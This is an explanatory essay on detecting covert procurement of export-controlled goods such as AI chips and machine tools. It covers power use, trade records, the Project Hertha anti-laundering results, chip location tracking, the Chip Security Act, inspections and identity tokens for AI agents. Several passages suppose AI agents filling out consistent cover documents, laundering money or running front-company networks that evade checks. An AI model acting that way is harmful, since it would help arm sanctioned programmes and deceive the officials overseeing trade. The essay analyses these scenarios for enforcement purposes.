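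Power use is also a good test for computers. The servers that Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered for a company in Thailand included 600 with a controlled chip. If each needed 10 kilowatts, a plausible figure for a large AI server, those 600 would need 6 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than an ordinary office building could supply.

Arnold suggests using AI to look for contradictions in trade documents, such as a shipment of textiles that weighs as much as heavy machinery. A careful AI agent would avoid that contradiction when filling out the sender's form, so the check should use the weight from the port's scales.

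Lenders can have useful records too, because a bank that lends against chips has its own reasons to record accurately where its collateral is. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Under Investigation For Nvidia Blackwell Diversion To China* says that loan documents place restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States. Head Topics is a news aggregator and its account is confused in places, so this is weak evidence about Megaspeed.

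These tests will raise suspicions about some honest firms. A new machine shop has no import history and may not hire anyone until the machine arrives. A company that rents space in a data centre has no large electricity bill of its own. The officer may also need a court order to see a bill, or the help of a foreign government if the firm is abroad.

A real business that buys for a covert network can pass every test. Iraq's secret stake in H & H Metalform gave it a working German firm with its own staff and premises. If a real gearbox factory orders one machine more than it needs and sends it on, its power use and payroll will look normal. To get this protection, a network has to buy or corrupt a real company, and AI does little to lower the cost of either.

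### Project Hertha

Banks already monitor payments for signs of money laundering, and a front company's payments can show similar signs. A common one is money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, as happened when Alan Hao Hsu paid a deposit to Lenovo. However, if a network uses several banks, each bank sees only some of the payments.

The operator of a payment system, which carries payments between banks, can see more. *Project Hertha*, published by the BIS Innovation Hub in June 2025, tested whether the operator could help banks find criminal accounts. The hub is part of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, and ran the project with the Bank of England.

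All the data were synthetic. The team used AI models trained on anonymised bank records to generate a year of payments by invented customers of eight invented banks. This produced 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. The team then added 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. The schemes used about 1% of the accounts.

The payment system's model received only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, plus coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The banks' models also had details about their own customers and the payments they made by other methods. The team trained the models on seven types of scheme in the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months, including three types that were not in the training data. In each test, the model flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest risk scores.

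| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The hub puts the gain from cooperation at 12% overall and 26% on new schemes. These are relative figures, and the table shows increases of five and eight percentage points respectively. Cooperation helped most with complicated schemes that used many accounts at different banks.

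Even in the best result, roughly half of the flagged accounts were innocent, because the models flagged about as many accounts as there were criminal ones and found only 49% of the criminal ones. Flagging fewer accounts reduces false alarms. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, about 95% of them were criminal. But if 1% of the test accounts were criminal, those 500 included only about a fifth of the criminal accounts.

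The banks in the Hertha comparison already used machine learning, and the 26% gain came from giving them the payment system's scores. Hertha did not test rules-based systems, although Arnold says it found new criminal behaviour that those systems had missed, and calls it the most compelling evidence that AI is useful here.

The results may also not carry over to procurement. Hertha left out business accounts, cross-border payment systems, sanctions lists and records of beneficial owners. A procurement model would also need confirmed cases to train on, because models without labelled examples found only 6% of criminal accounts in Hertha, compared with 39% for models that had them. The US Justice Department counted about 250 procurement cases in five years, far fewer than Hertha's 2,000 schemes. All 250 had been detected, so a model trained on them might find careless networks but miss many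 careful ones.

Honest traders would also cause false alarms. A company that buys machines to order often receives a customer's money and pays the manufacturer a few days later, as Hsu did. The check is most likely to fail when a network makes a single payment from an account with years of ordinary business.

Arnold also proposes "circuit breakers" that would freeze a chain of payments for human review if software moved money unusually fast, for example through ten countries in ten seconds. They might stop an AI agent from laundering money. But a front company buying a machine tool may need only two payments, a deposit and the balance, months apart.

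### Visiting the buyer

After delivery, an inspector can go to the buyer's address and compare the serial numbers there with the exporter's list. This tests the cover story's central claim, that the goods are with the stated end user. A missing machine may be away for repair or at another of the firm's sites, so its absence is not always evidence of a crime. A visit can also fail if the network stages the goods, as prosecutors say the defendants in the $2.5 billion server case did.

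The Megaspeed investigation shows how long an inspection can take to have consequences. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the US Commerce Department began the investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. According to Head Topics, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

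Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the government said its monitoring systems first identified suspicious activity, so the case may have begun without an informant. In its November 2026 statement, the government announced no charges against Megaspeed or its chief executive. It is also unclear why the case took so long. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's work came to a sudden halt, but the government says the Justice Department took the lead.

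### Chips that report their location

The time an AI chip takes to answer a message can help to show where the chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 100*t* kilometres from the sender.

Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. If the reply takes 50 milliseconds, the chip could be in either city. Network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip, so a slow reply may be a false alarm. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that it really comes from that chip.

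Nvidia already has software of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It uses response times and other server data to assess whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the operator's servers sends the data to Nvidia, and that the two newest generations of chip can also prove their identity cryptographically.

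On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But the company has not said how it will enforce the rule or punish those who break it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

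A smuggled chip would probably stop reporting once someone removed it from the server. That could alert Nvidia, but chips also stop reporting when they break or their owner disconnects them. The rule also leaves out many buyers, such as Janford Realtor, the alleged front company in Florida, which was neither foreign nor a neocloud.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version lists site audits, written statements from licence holders and location signals as possible methods. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version does not require chipmakers to add location tracking and lets the Commerce Department waive some rules.

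The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, and it is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

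In March the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory suggests that at least some tracking is practical.

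Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" audits in the committee's version need not be random or at short notice, so a company might have time to move incriminating goods before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers show why this matters. The version Rehman read also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement.

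Even perfect location tracking would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia while every chip stays at its declared location. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chip exports if the supplier knows that a large data centre will serve companies based in China or certain other countries. To enforce this, officials will need to know who the data centre's customers are as well as where it is.

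### The Huawei chip that TSMC made

Investigators can also examine what the hidden buyer makes with the goods. TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart, examined an AI chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei and found that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, appeared to have manufactured it. US export controls restrict such work for Huawei. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the apparent violation to the US government.

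Grunewald (2025) writes in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that the violation came to light only because of this discovery. Nobody had to notice a faulty form or persuade an insider to talk. A chip carries physical evidence of how it was made, which neither Huawei nor an AI-run network could have removed by improving the paperwork.

But by then TSMC had shipped millions of chips to China, reportedly enough for Huawei to build more than a million of its Ascend 910C processors. TechInsights could examine the product only once it existed, after the manufacturer had already done most of the manufacturing.

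How much a delay matters depends on how much the buyer needs. If a network sends 50,000 chips a month, a check that takes 20 months will miss a million of them, but it can still stop later shipments. A missile workshop may need only one machine tool. A check that finds the purchase afterward can help officials cut off spare parts and punish the sellers, but the workshop will already have the machine.

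This kind of check also needs a product outsiders can obtain. Anyone can try to buy a Huawei chip, but outsiders may not see a missile part until someone fires the missile.

### Too few inspectors, too many ordinary purchases

According to Grunewald, one US export control officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in June 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a newer figure. The US government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump took office, but those figures don't measure how many sites its officers can visit.

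Even a few inspections could threaten a large network if officials chose the sites at random. Suppose an officer can visit 150 of the 3,000 relevant sites each year. A single front company then has a 5% chance of a visit, while a network of 40 front companies has about an 87% chance of at least one. If staged goods fool the officer half the time, the network's chance of discovery falls to about 64%.

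Officials with little time tend to visit the companies that look most suspicious. This favours an AI-run network, because its well-prepared documents may keep it from being chosen. Choosing some companies at random would remove that advantage, but most of those visits would be to honest companies.

An American officer also needs the host country's permission to inspect. Singapore took part in the Megaspeed inspection, but Grunewald points out that other governments may not share American priorities. If a government refuses inspections, US officials can deny licences for exports to that country, which would also hurt its honest buyers.

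Honest firms already spend heavily on compliance. Banks reportedly spend more than $200 billion a year complying with financial crime rules, according to the BIS Innovation Hub. Alvarez & Marsal advises data centre operators to verify who can use their machines, log what those people do and investigate unusual activity. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in recommending many checks, but even a shorter list would burden a small operator.

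Many useful purchases would escape these checks because they need no licence. A workshop can buy steel, cutting tools and less powerful vacuum pumps without any official seeing an end-user statement. "Catch-all" rules may require a licence even for ordinary goods if the exporter knows they are for a weapons programme. But an exporter that believes the cover story will not know to apply for one.

### Identity checks for AI agents

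Arnold would add checks on the AI agents themselves. He wants governments to extend export controls and sanctions enforcement to cloud companies. He also proposes identity checks on these companies' customers, which would cover anyone renting enough computing power to run a network of agents.

The threshold is hard to set. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, but an agent that writes to machine-tool makers needs very little computing power. A threshold low enough to cover such an agent would also cover a vast number of ordinary customers. A network could also use its own computers, or rent from a provider in a country without the rule. Arnold himself describes the existing regulations as a patchwork that North Korea and Iran can exploit.

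He also proposes that AI agents should need a digital identity token, linked to a verified person, to connect to a bank's systems. The bank could refuse access to any agent without one. This could work better than the cloud rule because a network needs banks even if it needs little computing power.

The name on a token could be a nominee's, as with a cloud account. An agent might also use the bank's ordinary website under a customer's name, and the bank would then have to recognise that software was operating the account. The records would also reveal much about the finances of honest people who use agents to pay their bills.

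The tokens would be most useful for link analysis. If banks could compare them, they might find the same nominee's token at 20 companies that claim to be unrelated.
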